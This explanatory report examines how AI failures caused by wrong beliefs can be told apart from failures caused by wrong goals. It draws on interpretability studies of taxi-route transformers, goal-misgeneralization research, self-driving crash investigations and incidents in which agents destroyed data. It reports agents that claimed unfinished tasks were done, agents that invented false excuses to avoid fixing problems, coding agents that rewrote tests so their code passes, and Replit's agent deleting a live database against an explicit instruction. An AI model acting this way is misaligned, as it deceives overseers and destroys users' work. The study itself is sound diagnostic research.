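In the stress test, the feature for a wrong corner was the strongest at 1.5% of steps, and in about two thirds of these cases the network recovered the right position within five moves. Most slips don't lead to an illegal turn in the meantime, because corners that the network easily confuses tend to allow the same moves, even if they are at opposite ends of Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues grouped the corners by their legal moves, which gave 104 groups, and found that 91% of corners had a feature closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. They call this affordance packing, an affordance being an action that a situation allows. The wrong corner typically shared all its legal moves with the right one in harmless slips, but only a third in the slips from the first row of the table.

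The grouping appears early in training because a network can predict legal moves without knowing exactly where the taxi is. After 1% of training, the smaller network's features gave the right legal moves for 98% of corners, but the researchers could reliably identify only 22% of corners from them. Vafa and colleagues had suggested in their 2025 paper that networks may rely on "coarsened state representations" of this kind instead of a coherent world model. In the fully trained taxi network, the grouping exists alongside precise positions and makes errors less harmful.

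This protection keeps moves legal but does not make them sensible. In Manhattan, a wrong turn onto a real street adds a few blocks to the trip. On a computer, the command that deletes a directory works on temporary files and on the only copy of an experiment. If an agent's network represented these two directories similarly because they allow the same commands, the agent could confuse them without causing an error message. Beckmann and colleagues studied only taxi networks, so it is an open question whether language models group situations this way.

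### How much does a better position signal repair?

If localization is the main problem, then supplying the right position should fix most of the failures. Beckmann and colleagues tried this by adding the true corner's feature to the network's activity after every move. In the stress test, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, so about two thirds of the failures disappeared.

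The repair worked less well for detours. In this test, the researchers forced the network, with 75% probability at each move, to take the legal turn it considered least likely. The network's success rate rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so about three quarters of the failures remained. Some of these were probably not localization failures of the kind the edit could fix. Without the repair, the network made an illegal move on about 26% of detour rides and stopped in the wrong place on another 11%. The edit also left the interference in place, and a stronger edit might have done more. On this evidence, localization explains most of the illegal turns in the stress test and an uncertain share of the detour failures.

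The researchers also examined how detours cause failures. A single forced turn did not noticeably weaken the position signal. But repeated forced turns drove the taxi away from its destination on very unlikely routes, and the signal tends to be weak under both of these conditions.

The compression score also needs a new interpretation, because most of the incoherence it measures seems to arise when the network uses its map on long rides. The network had scored about 0.5, which had seemed to mean that it had two different pictures of the same corner about half the time. But when Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, they could read the correct shared corner at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, the score was 0.98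 for destinations up to four moves away and 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. The longest continuations typically had about 85 moves, and a pair had to pass on 30 of them, so a single low probability among roughly 2,500 moves was enough to fail the pair. The network's directions are still incoherent, because they can't all be true of one city.

Vafa's group doesn't appear to have replied publicly. Two of the preprint's authors, Beckmann and Queloz, already had a position in the wider debate. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), they argued that findings from inside language models make it increasingly hard to regard them as mere imitators. Still, the preprint's central experiments include controls, such as edits with random features, that could have contradicted its conclusions.

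### The networks that failed worst

The case for an accurate map is much weaker for the two networks trained on efficient routes, which did far worse on detours. Beckmann and colleagues ran their tests on all three of the original networks and on two smaller ones that a different team had trained on the same random walks:

| Network | Corners with readable position | Corners where teleportation usually works | Next corner read correctly | Compass error | Detours completed |
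|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 26° | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23° | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18° | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 17° | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, extra training objective | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 18° | 78.5% |

The first two networks track the direction of the destination fairly well but show little sign of a usable street map. On an efficient route, that direction nearly always helps to predict the next turn, so such a network could do well on ordinary rides and fail as soon as something pushed it off its route.

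The first column probably makes these two networks look worse than they are, because it depends on simple averages. In a separate test on the shortest-path network, a trained probe identified the current corner 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averages, so this network contains a good deal of information about its position. But there is little evidence that it uses this information to choose its moves. When the researchers used the probe's directions for teleportation, the edit worked only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the averages. Beckmann and colleagues did not trace these two networks' failures step by step, as they did for the random-walk network, so the older explanation, that the map itself is wrong, may still be correct for these two.

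This matters beyond taxis because most training data come from people who were trying to get something done, so the data resemble efficient routes more than random walks. The random-walk result therefore doesn't show that a system trained on such data has an accurate map.

### Does a different training method help?

The last network in the table comes from a method designed to make transformers keep better track of their state. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so ordinary training doesn't force it to keep a complete, up-to-date summary of the situation. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second task to encourage this. During training, a small extra network receives the transformer's current internal state, hₜ, and the next token, and predicts the transformer's next internal state, hₜ₊₁. Training also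 adjusts the transformer to make this prediction possible. For the taxi, the state at one corner plus the move "east" should be enough to work out the state at the next corner, without going back over the whole route.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if a transformer predicted both the next token and its own next state perfectly, its current state hₜ would contain everything in the past that helps to predict the future. Real training only approximates this. In their tests, the new method raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71, and the share of valid routes under frequent random detours from 85% to 95%. A simpler method, in which the transformer predicts several tokens ahead, did equally well on detours. When Beckmann and colleagues retested the released networks, compression rose less, from 0.52 to 0.56, and success on their harsher detour test rose by only one percentage point. But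 the new method did reduce localization errors. Under stress, the network trained with it represented a wrong corner most strongly at 0.24% of steps, compared with 0.56% for the network of the same size with ordinary training.

The large network's rate was 1.52%, although its map was about as good as the small ones'. The two small networks went through the training routes six times and the large one only once, so we can't conclude that smaller networks localize better. The extra training may have made the small networks better at using much the same map.

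There is little evidence so far that the method improves language models. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, and the best version averaged 59.2% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training.

### Language models that don't use what they represent

The taxi network's map is in its weights, but a language model can also form a map of something new while it reads a prompt. The hidden-grid experiment by Lepori and colleagues, described in the previous section, showed that open models could form such a map and still fail to apply a rule to it. The researchers also gave four of these models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, an easier task in which a model read a walk through a hidden grid or line of words and only had to name a word that could come next.

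The result depended on where the walk appeared. The models usually gave a valid word when the walk was at the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They struggled when the same walk was in the user's message, separated from the answer by a few formatting tokens, even though their internal activity reflected the hidden layout at least as well. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert, because a researcher can find it but it plays no causal role in the answer. A longer walk did not help. Putting the walk in the user's message also required the models to follow an instruction, which may account for part of the difference.

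In the rule task, when the words from the walk appeared again in the examples of the rule, their representations reflected the grid less accurately than they had during the walk. The models had formed a map, but they may have failed because they did not carry it over to the part of the prompt where they needed it.

The stronger reasoning models mostly did reasonably well at naming the next word, so this weakness may shrink as models improve. Their failures on the rule task are harder to interpret because the researchers had no access to the models' internal activity. When asked to describe the layout behind a walk, the two Gemini models usually but not always recognised a grid of the right size, and the researchers didn't check whether the models had put the words in the right places. Some of these failures may therefore come from a wrong map.

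### Correct knowledge in the wrong situation

In the closed bridge accident, the planner had a false belief about how the city works. These experiments add a different kind of accident, in which an agent has correct general knowledge but is wrong about which situation it is in. Suppose an agent has learned that it is allowed to delete a test database but must never delete a live one. If it mistakes the live database for the test one, it may delete the live one while following a good rule. This is still a capability failure and not misalignment, because the agent would have acted differently if it had known which database it was working on.

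Such an agent would pass an exam about databases, and more training on the difference between live and test systems would not help it much. To reveal the problem, a test would have to put the agent in situations where its position is hard to track. For the taxi network, these situations were long rides with the destination still far away, which short tests would rarely reach. Long agent tasks could cause similar failures, although one small network is weak evidence for that. The network's position signal also weakened before many of its illegal moves, which suggests that developers could monitor such signals.

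Localization errors should be easier to prevent in agents than in the taxi network, which had to infer its position from its own moves. An agent can usually look up which machine, account or directory it is using, but it has to do so at the right moment and interpret the answer correctly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents with access to an external simulator for predicting the results of their actions often didn't use it, and sometimes misinterpreted its predictions when they did. A clear "live" label would prevent the database agent's accident only if the agent read it before deleting anything.

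## How can a wrong belief be told apart from a wrong goal?

The database agent in the previous section mistook a live database for a test one. An agent that gave too little weight to losing the data could do the same damage, but better information would not correct its behavior and might help it do more harm.

### The standard distinction

The best-known examples come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets its only reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but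 generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent kept its skills but seemed to pursue something, such as moving right, that had matched the intended goal only in training. In a capability failure, it would have died or got stuck. They suggest that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment changes, and that its goal roughly corresponds to what it treats as rewarding.

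They also propose measuring the difference by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, this method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that reliably went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

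But this measure can't tell a wrong goal from a wrong belief. An agent that was pursuing the coin but wrongly believed it was at the far right would also run there competently. Another experiment gives slight evidence against that belief. The researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. It had passed the place where the coin had always been, so it probably wasn't looking for a coin beside the wall. The agent also did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, but varied training could correct a wrong belief as well as a wrong goal.

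*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter definition that applies to any learning system. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in a new situation, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits another goal instead. Behaviour fits a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally.

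Their main example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that chose a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing points. The agent's past rewards were part of its input, so it had the information to work out that something was wrong.

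The definition depends on what counts as a capability, which Shah and colleagues define only provisionally. They count a model as capable of a task if people can quickly tune it to do the task well, for example with a better prompt or a little further training. They hope for better definitions.

This is a difficulty because quick tuning can also supply a missing fact. Suppose adding one line, "the old bridge is closed", makes the route planner find another way. Under the provisional definition, the planner was already capable, and its behaviour fits the goal of sending cars over the old bridge. The definition, read literally, could therefore count a wrong belief as goal misgeneralization.

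A hypothetical example in the same paper avoids this problem. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, a scheduling assistant learns to book restaurants for a user called Alice. During the pandemic, it keeps booking them even though it knows she would prefer video calls. The example assumes that the assistant knows this, but with a real system someone has to establish what it knew.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent with separate parts for belief and goal. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a reward model scores states. The agent plans by predicting the results of many action sequences and choosing the sequence with the best score. A better transition model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is biased, a better transition model could make things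 worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

Suppose a cleaning agent's reward model counts only free disk space. As long as its transition model wrongly predicts that it can't delete protected folders, the agent leaves them alone. If its developers correct that error, the agent will delete those folders too. Relatedly, Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous than capability failure.

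Some real systems represent beliefs and goals separately. PlaNet, an agent that Ngo and colleagues describe, has separate learned models for estimating the current state, predicting the next one and predicting reward. A localization error, a wrong map and a wrong goal would each be in a different model, where researchers could look for it. A language model has no such division, and Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far such networks plan towards goals they represent internally.

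### Two agents that delete the same folder

Without separate parts to inspect, an observer has only the agent's behaviour, which may not be enough. Suppose an agent can delete a folder to free up disk space. It gains 1 if the folder is a spare copy and loses 1,000 if the folder is live, meaning that people are still using it. Keeping the folder is worth 0. If p is the chance that the folder is live, then:

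expected value of deleting = (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000

The true chance is 0.2, so the expected value is −199.2, and the agent should keep the folder. But two different faults would lead it to delete:

| Agent | Believed chance of "live" | Loss it counts if live | Expected value of deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.2 | 1,000 | −199.2 |
| Misinformed | 0.0001 | 1,000 | +0.90 |
| Indifferent | 0.2 | 1 | +0.60 |

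The misinformed agent has the right goal and a wrong belief. The indifferent agent has the right belief and a wrong goal. If L is the loss that an agent counts, it will delete whenever

p / (1 − p) × L < 1

This product is about 0.1 for the misinformed agent and 0.25 for the indifferent one. Someone who sees only the deletion learns that the product is below 1, but not which factor is too small. Watching the agents delete a hundred more folders of the same kind would not help. Langosco and colleagues describe a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer a goal from behaviour. Two goals can each explain everything an agent has done so far, and researchers can tell them apart only in a situation where the goals lead to different actions.

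An agent might also have the right belief and the right goal but delete the folder anyway, because it doesn't use them when it chooses. Okcu and colleagues measure this with the "belief-action gap", which is the value an agent loses compared with the best action under its own belief and preferences. The gap is zero for both the misinformed and the indifferent agent, since deleting is the best choice given what each believes and prefers. The gap is 199.2 for an agent that has the sound agent's belief and preferences but still deletes the folder.

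In their grid world, the average gap of the language model gpt-oss-20b fell from 0.467 before it reasoned to 0.268 afterwards. Yet the researchers could read its position less precisely from its internal activity after it reasoned. Reasoning seems to have brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs without improving the beliefs. But the researchers had to infer its preferences from its actions, and they say their measures don't identify the cause of any particular failure.

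### Correcting the belief

A better test is to correct the agent's belief, leave everything else the same and see whether its behaviour changes. If someone tells both agents that the chance of "live" is 0.2, the misinformed agent will now expect −199.2 from deleting the folder and will keep it. The indifferent agent already believed this and will still delete it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, recommend this kind of experiment, in which researchers vary a prompt to change a model's beliefs and measure the effect on its actions. The repair of the taxi network's position signal, described earlier, was a test of this kind.

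The correction has to be the right size. If someone tells the agents that the folder is certainly live, the indifferent agent expects −1 from deleting it and keeps it, just as the misinformed agent does. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the indifferent agent had only been misinformed. One solution is to raise the benefit of deleting the folder. If the space freed is worth 10, the misinformed agent, now certain that the folder is live, expects −990 and keeps it, while the indifferent agent expects +9 and deletes it.

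A further problem is that language models may respond to the wording of a correction instead of its content. Okcu and colleagues inserted into the model's reasoning a sentence stating that its second-choice action was correct. When the model assigned a probability below 70% to the action it would eventually take, the sentence changed its preferred action every time. When the probability was 95% or more, the sentence still did so in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence did so in only 9.6%.

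A correction such as "this folder is live, so don't delete it" would therefore reveal little, since the model might just follow the suggestion. The tester should instead state only the fact, compare the result with that of a neutral sentence, and check that the belief changed. Okcu and colleagues recorded 682 changes in the model's preferred action, and only 14 coincided with any of its six reports about the grid becoming right or wrong.

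The model also has to believe the correction. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it seemed to really believe this, and they found it very hard to change its mind. But they also used scenarios from MASK, a set of honesty tests, including one in which the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents. In these scenarios, asking Gemini to stop role-playing almost always brought it back to its real identity. A prompt can therefore change what a model believes or just give it a role to play. A model that treats the folder as part of a story may delete it even if it would leave a real one alone.

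*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) also found that a fictional context changes a model's preferences. The paper points out that a low rate of harmful actions can come either from refusals or from responses that never reach a decision. If an agent stops deleting folders after a correction, the tester should check that it chose to keep them and didn't get stuck.

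Predicting the effect of changing an agent's beliefs or desires is difficult, even in simulations where researchers can set both exactly. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that uses the first half of a simulated agent's path to infer its beliefs and desires separately. The researchers then changed a belief or a desire and compared the model's predictions with the goal the simulated agent would now pursue. That goal was among the model's top five predictions in 33–47% of cases, which is well above chance but not good enough to diagnose an individual accident.

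Correcting a false belief doesn't always show whether the belief or the goal caused the action. If the agent stops, the false belief was probably necessary for the action, which supports calling it an accident. But an agent with a wrong goal might also stop if the new information made the action less useful to it, for example by revealing that someone would notice. If the agent has clearly accepted the correction and still acts as before, a wrong goal is the most likely cause but not the only possible one. For example, the grid-world model that walked into a wall it had correctly reported almost certainly didn't have the goal of hitting walls.

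### When the agent could have checked

We can call a wrong belief negligent if the agent could easily have corrected it before acting. Suppose the agent can find out whether the folder is live by opening it. Should it open the folder before acting?

The misinformed agent expects a value of 0.8999 from deleting the folder immediately. If it opens the folder first, it can delete a spare copy and keep a live one, which raises the expected value to 0.9999. Checking is therefore worth 0.1 to the agent, even though it thinks there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the folder is live. If opening the folder lowers the value by only 0.01, an agent with this belief and the right goal should open it. An agent that doesn't must have a fault besides its wrong estimate.

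Failing to check is not in itself evidence of a wrong goal. The indifferent agent expects 0.6 without a check and 0.8 with one, so it gains 0.2 by checking, twice as much as the misinformed agent does. An agent that fails to check may not have realised that it could, or it may have overestimated the drawbacks of checking.

Training might also have rewarded the agent for finishing quickly and never penalised it for skipping a check. This is closer to misalignment, because the agent would have learned to value speed more than its users do. A tester could look for this by increasing the damage a mistake would do. If the agent then checks more often, it is giving that damage at least some weight. If it never checks, even when checking takes no extra time or effort and it can describe the danger, better information about folders probably won't solve the problem.

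### Is apparent incompetence often misalignment?

The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that many apparently stupid mistakes come from wrong goals. In its main example, a military drone shoots a child. The drone may be bad at aiming, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because every soldier in its training data wore a hat and every civilian was bareheaded. The essay applies the same reasoning to chatbots that make up answers because training rewarded guessing, and to coding agents that rewrite a test so that their program passes.

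We could say that the drone has the goal of shooting people in hats, or that it has the goal of shooting soldiers and believes that everyone in a hat is a soldier. Both descriptions predict the same shot. Their predictions differ only if the drone can use the information that this person in a hat is a child. If it is too simple to do so, it has no separate belief to correct, and there may be no fact about which description is right.

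A commenter objected that the essay's concept of misalignment is too loose, since it could cover any departure from ideal behaviour, including ordinary software bugs. The essay allows that a coding agent may sincerely be trying to do what the user wants but not understand that the user wants to keep certain files, which is a capability failure by the definitions used here.

False claims are harder to classify. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, discusses whether they are specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a training objective but not its purpose. One researcher she interviewed thought that whether to call them specification gaming or a simple capability failure was a matter of judgement.

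Checking what information the model has helps tell the two apart. A model whose training data ended before an election has a wrong belief if it names the previous president as the current one. If a model answers confidently but, when asked separately, gives its answer a 30% chance of being right, it has fairly good information about its own uncertainty and doesn't use it in the answer. That failure looks more like misalignment if training rewarded confident guesses.

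It is often unclear what training rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. The model may have learned from harmless questions to be informative even when the answer is harmful. Or the human raters may have preferred harmful answers like this one, since their instructions put helpfulness above harmlessness. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the question open.

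The best evidence that recent agents misrepresent their work comes from Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The post reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and, less severely, Opus 4.6 often stopped partway through a large task and claimed to have finished. When asked whether it had followed the full instructions, the agent typically admitted immediately that it had not. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new computers, and the script failed with error messages. The agent reported that the task was done, but when asked later, it knew about the failure. The post attributes this to a learned tendency to seek the appearance of success, not to a deliberate plan to deceive.

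A reader of the Redwood Research blog asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess its work accurately. A model's ability to recognise its own limits is a capability, and the reader thought current models largely lack it.

The admissions count against this explanation, because they suggest the models could assess their work when asked. However, the question may have prompted a check the agent had not yet made, or the agent may have taken it as a hint that something was wrong, which the post says models sometimes do when asked to look for problems. A fairer test would also ask the question after finished tasks, to see whether the agent then says yes. The failed script is stronger evidence, because the error messages appeared before the agent made its report.

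This evidence comes mainly from one person's experience with unusually difficult tasks, and according to the post itself, many of its examples could be capability problems. The evidence shows that some apparent incompetence is probably misalignment, but not how much.

### Beliefs that bend to fit the task

A wrong belief may also be motivated, meaning that a system arrives at it because it permits something the system is already inclined to do. A Redwood Research post describes agents that refused to fix problems a reviewer had found, citing "time constraints" that didn't exist. When the author blocked one excuse, the agent often gave another, such as that the problem was a documented limitation or something for future work. When questioned, it said that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. But the author warns that a model's account of its own motives may be little better than another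 model's guess from the transcript, and that it is hard to tell whether the agents believed their excuses.

A single correction may not be enough to tell a wrong belief from a wrong goal. An agent that is honestly mistaken should drop the harmful action once it accepts the truth. An agent with a motivated belief may also accept the correction, but then adopt another false belief that supports the same action. The tester therefore has to correct the agent more than once. If it still wants to delete a folder after three corrections, and has a new reason each time, its goal is a more likely explanation than three separate mistakes.

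A tester could also check whether the agent's goal affects its belief. Suppose the agent sees the same folder during two tasks, one of which needs more disk space. If it puts the chance that the folder is live at 20% when it has plenty of space and at 1% when it needs more, the need for space is probably distorting its estimate. The misinformed agent would estimate 0.01% both times.

A motivated wrong belief is hard to classify because the agent acts on a false belief about its situation, as in an accident, but its goal helped produce that belief. Teaching the agent more about folders might not help, since it could misuse the new information in the same way.

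### A proposal for sorting failures

One contributor to an online forum has proposed sorting agent failures into three types, with a test for each:

| Type of failure | What happens | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | The agent reads something important early in a long task, but it no longer affects the later decision | Repeat the information immediately before the decision |
| Failure to seek information | The danger is one question or tool call away, but the agent never looks | Give the agent a tool or prompt for requesting more information |
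| Gap in values | The agent takes in everything relevant and acts harmfully anyway | See whether the failure persists through both of the other tests |

These are proposals, and the post reports no results. The author predicts, based partly on personal experience with coding agents, that lost context and failure to seek information will explain the large majority of failures.

The tests would be fairly easy to run on recorded failures. Distinguishing lost context from failure to seek information is useful because an agent that lost track of a warning needs a reminder, while one that never looked needs to learn when to look. But the first test has the same weakness as other corrections made in words. Repeating "the archive is the only copy, so never delete it" restores a fact and also repeats an instruction. An agent that had given the instruction too little weight might now obey it, and the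 test would misclassify its earlier failure as lost context. Repeating only that the archive is the only copy would give a clearer result.

Not all the failures that persist through both tests would come from gaps in values either. Some agents would have asked for more information and misread the answer, and others would have had the right belief and goal but not acted on them. To find the gaps in values, a tester would still have to check what each agent believed when it acted.

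## Which real accidents came from a system misreading its situation?

Self-driving cars provide the best-documented cases. A car logs the objects it detects and where it predicts each will go, so investigators can see how it represented the scene before the accident. Misalignment is also an unlikely explanation, since nobody suspects these cars of trying to hit people. For each accident, we can ask what the car represented, what was true, what the car did, and whether it would have acted differently with a correct representation.

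### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the software never recognised

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but the automated system was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

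| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
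| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

To predict an object's path, the software combined its previous positions with a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally given the goal of driving along that lane. An unknown object got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software kept losing the evidence that the woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

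The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted the woman's path from her movement only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design did not allow for jaywalking. Like the route planner that treated bridges as always open, the car fitted each new observation to one of the explanations it already had. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash.

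A correct prediction would very probably have prevented the crash. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 243 feet away and travelling at 44.8 mph. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car needed about 140 feet to stop, and it had nearly 160 feet when it first classified the woman as a bicycle. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions after a reclassification. The company told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber was judging its own repair, but the distances make the claim plausible.

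The car's braking rules were also at fault. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software correctly registered that something was in the car's way, but it still did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. If, after the delay, hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would sound an alert and slow only gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

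Uber had also disabled the emergency braking system that Volvo built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. She had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

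### San Francisco, 2023: a frontal collision recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

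Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, analyzed why the car pulled over, and Cruise (2024) included the analysis in the investigation report it filed with a California regulator. The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact and a less urgent stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. It determined the point of impact from the last tracking data before the collision. By then the pedestrian was so close to the car that the laser sensors used for this could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her at the side of the car, so the car pulled over.

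An error in the car's stored map also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software wrongly determined that the car still had to move. How the software classified the pedestrian made no difference here, because it responded the same way to a collision with anything other than a vehicle.

New evidence did not correct the mistake. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. As her body resisted the car's motion, one of the wheels began to spin. The software never recognised that anyone was underneath, but it treated the mismatch between the wheels as a fault in the car and stopped it. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

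There is strong evidence that a correct belief would have prevented the dragging, because Cruise's engineers had written a rule that called for an emergency stop if the software recorded a frontal impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) also states that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software.

It is less clear whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the other driver hit her. Koopman, working from a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis, says the car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. She was then 21.5 feet ahead, and the car was travelling at 18.4 mph. At that speed, a car needs roughly 12 feet to stop under full braking on a dry road, so the system would have had about a third of a second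 to react.

The car could also have waited before moving. Cruise's remote assistants connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. One assistant later described seeing the pedestrian on the hood and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including whether anyone is underneath. He suggests that Cruise may have automated the move because people had criticised its stranded cars for blocking traffic.

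Cruise estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over 5 million miles. If such collisions happen at random, the chance of at least one in that distance is between 5% and 39%, so even a test as long as the fleet's whole history would probably have missed the fault.

### Waymo's school buses and flooded road

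In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. According to the NTSB, the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and nobody was hurt.

This car checked when it was uncertain, as the earlier discussion of negligent beliefs recommended, but the assistant gave it a wrong answer. It had stopped and was waiting, so it would probably have stayed there if the assistant had answered correctly.

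An ideal agent would still have compared the answer with the evidence from its own cameras. Suppose the car had put the chance of active signals at 70%, and remote assistants are wrong 5% of the time. After a "no", the chance would be:

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 11%

An 11% chance that children are about to cross is a good reason to keep waiting. The 11% figure is invented, and the NTSB's account doesn't explain how Waymo's software weighs a human's answer against its own observations.

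Many other school-bus incidents are harder to classify. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes before Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. In any of these cases, the car might have failed to recognise the bus's signals, or recognised them and applied the wrong rule.

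On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove onto an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be impassable. The software had therefore registered at least part of the danger. It may have underestimated the depth of the water, or it may have judged the risk correctly and responded too weakly. Better flood detection would help only in the first case.

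Public documents often don't give enough detail to tell whether a system misread its situation. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, describes another Waymo recall, for software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone. A car could do this because it didn't detect the closure or because it detected the closure but ignored it. The field for describing the cause is blank in the reports on this recall, the flood recall and the school-bus recall.

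### Software agents that destroyed data

The closest match among software agents is a July 2025 incident in which Google's Gemini command-line tool, which can run commands on a computer, lost a user's files. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, had asked it to move them into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. Each file therefore took the missing folder's name and overwrote the one before it.

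If this reconstruction is right, the agent falsely believed the folder existed, and it would almost certainly have acted differently if it had known otherwise. It was doing what Gupta had asked and had nothing to gain by losing his files. It could easily have checked by listing the folders before it moved anything.

The cause of the other well-known loss of data that month is less clear. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database. The agent later wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty results from the database. It may have wrongly concluded that the database was empty. But Lemkin's instruction ruled out the deletion whatever the database contained, so a correct belief about the data might not have stopped the agent.

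Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This separation helps whether an agent mistakes one database for the other or ignores an instruction.

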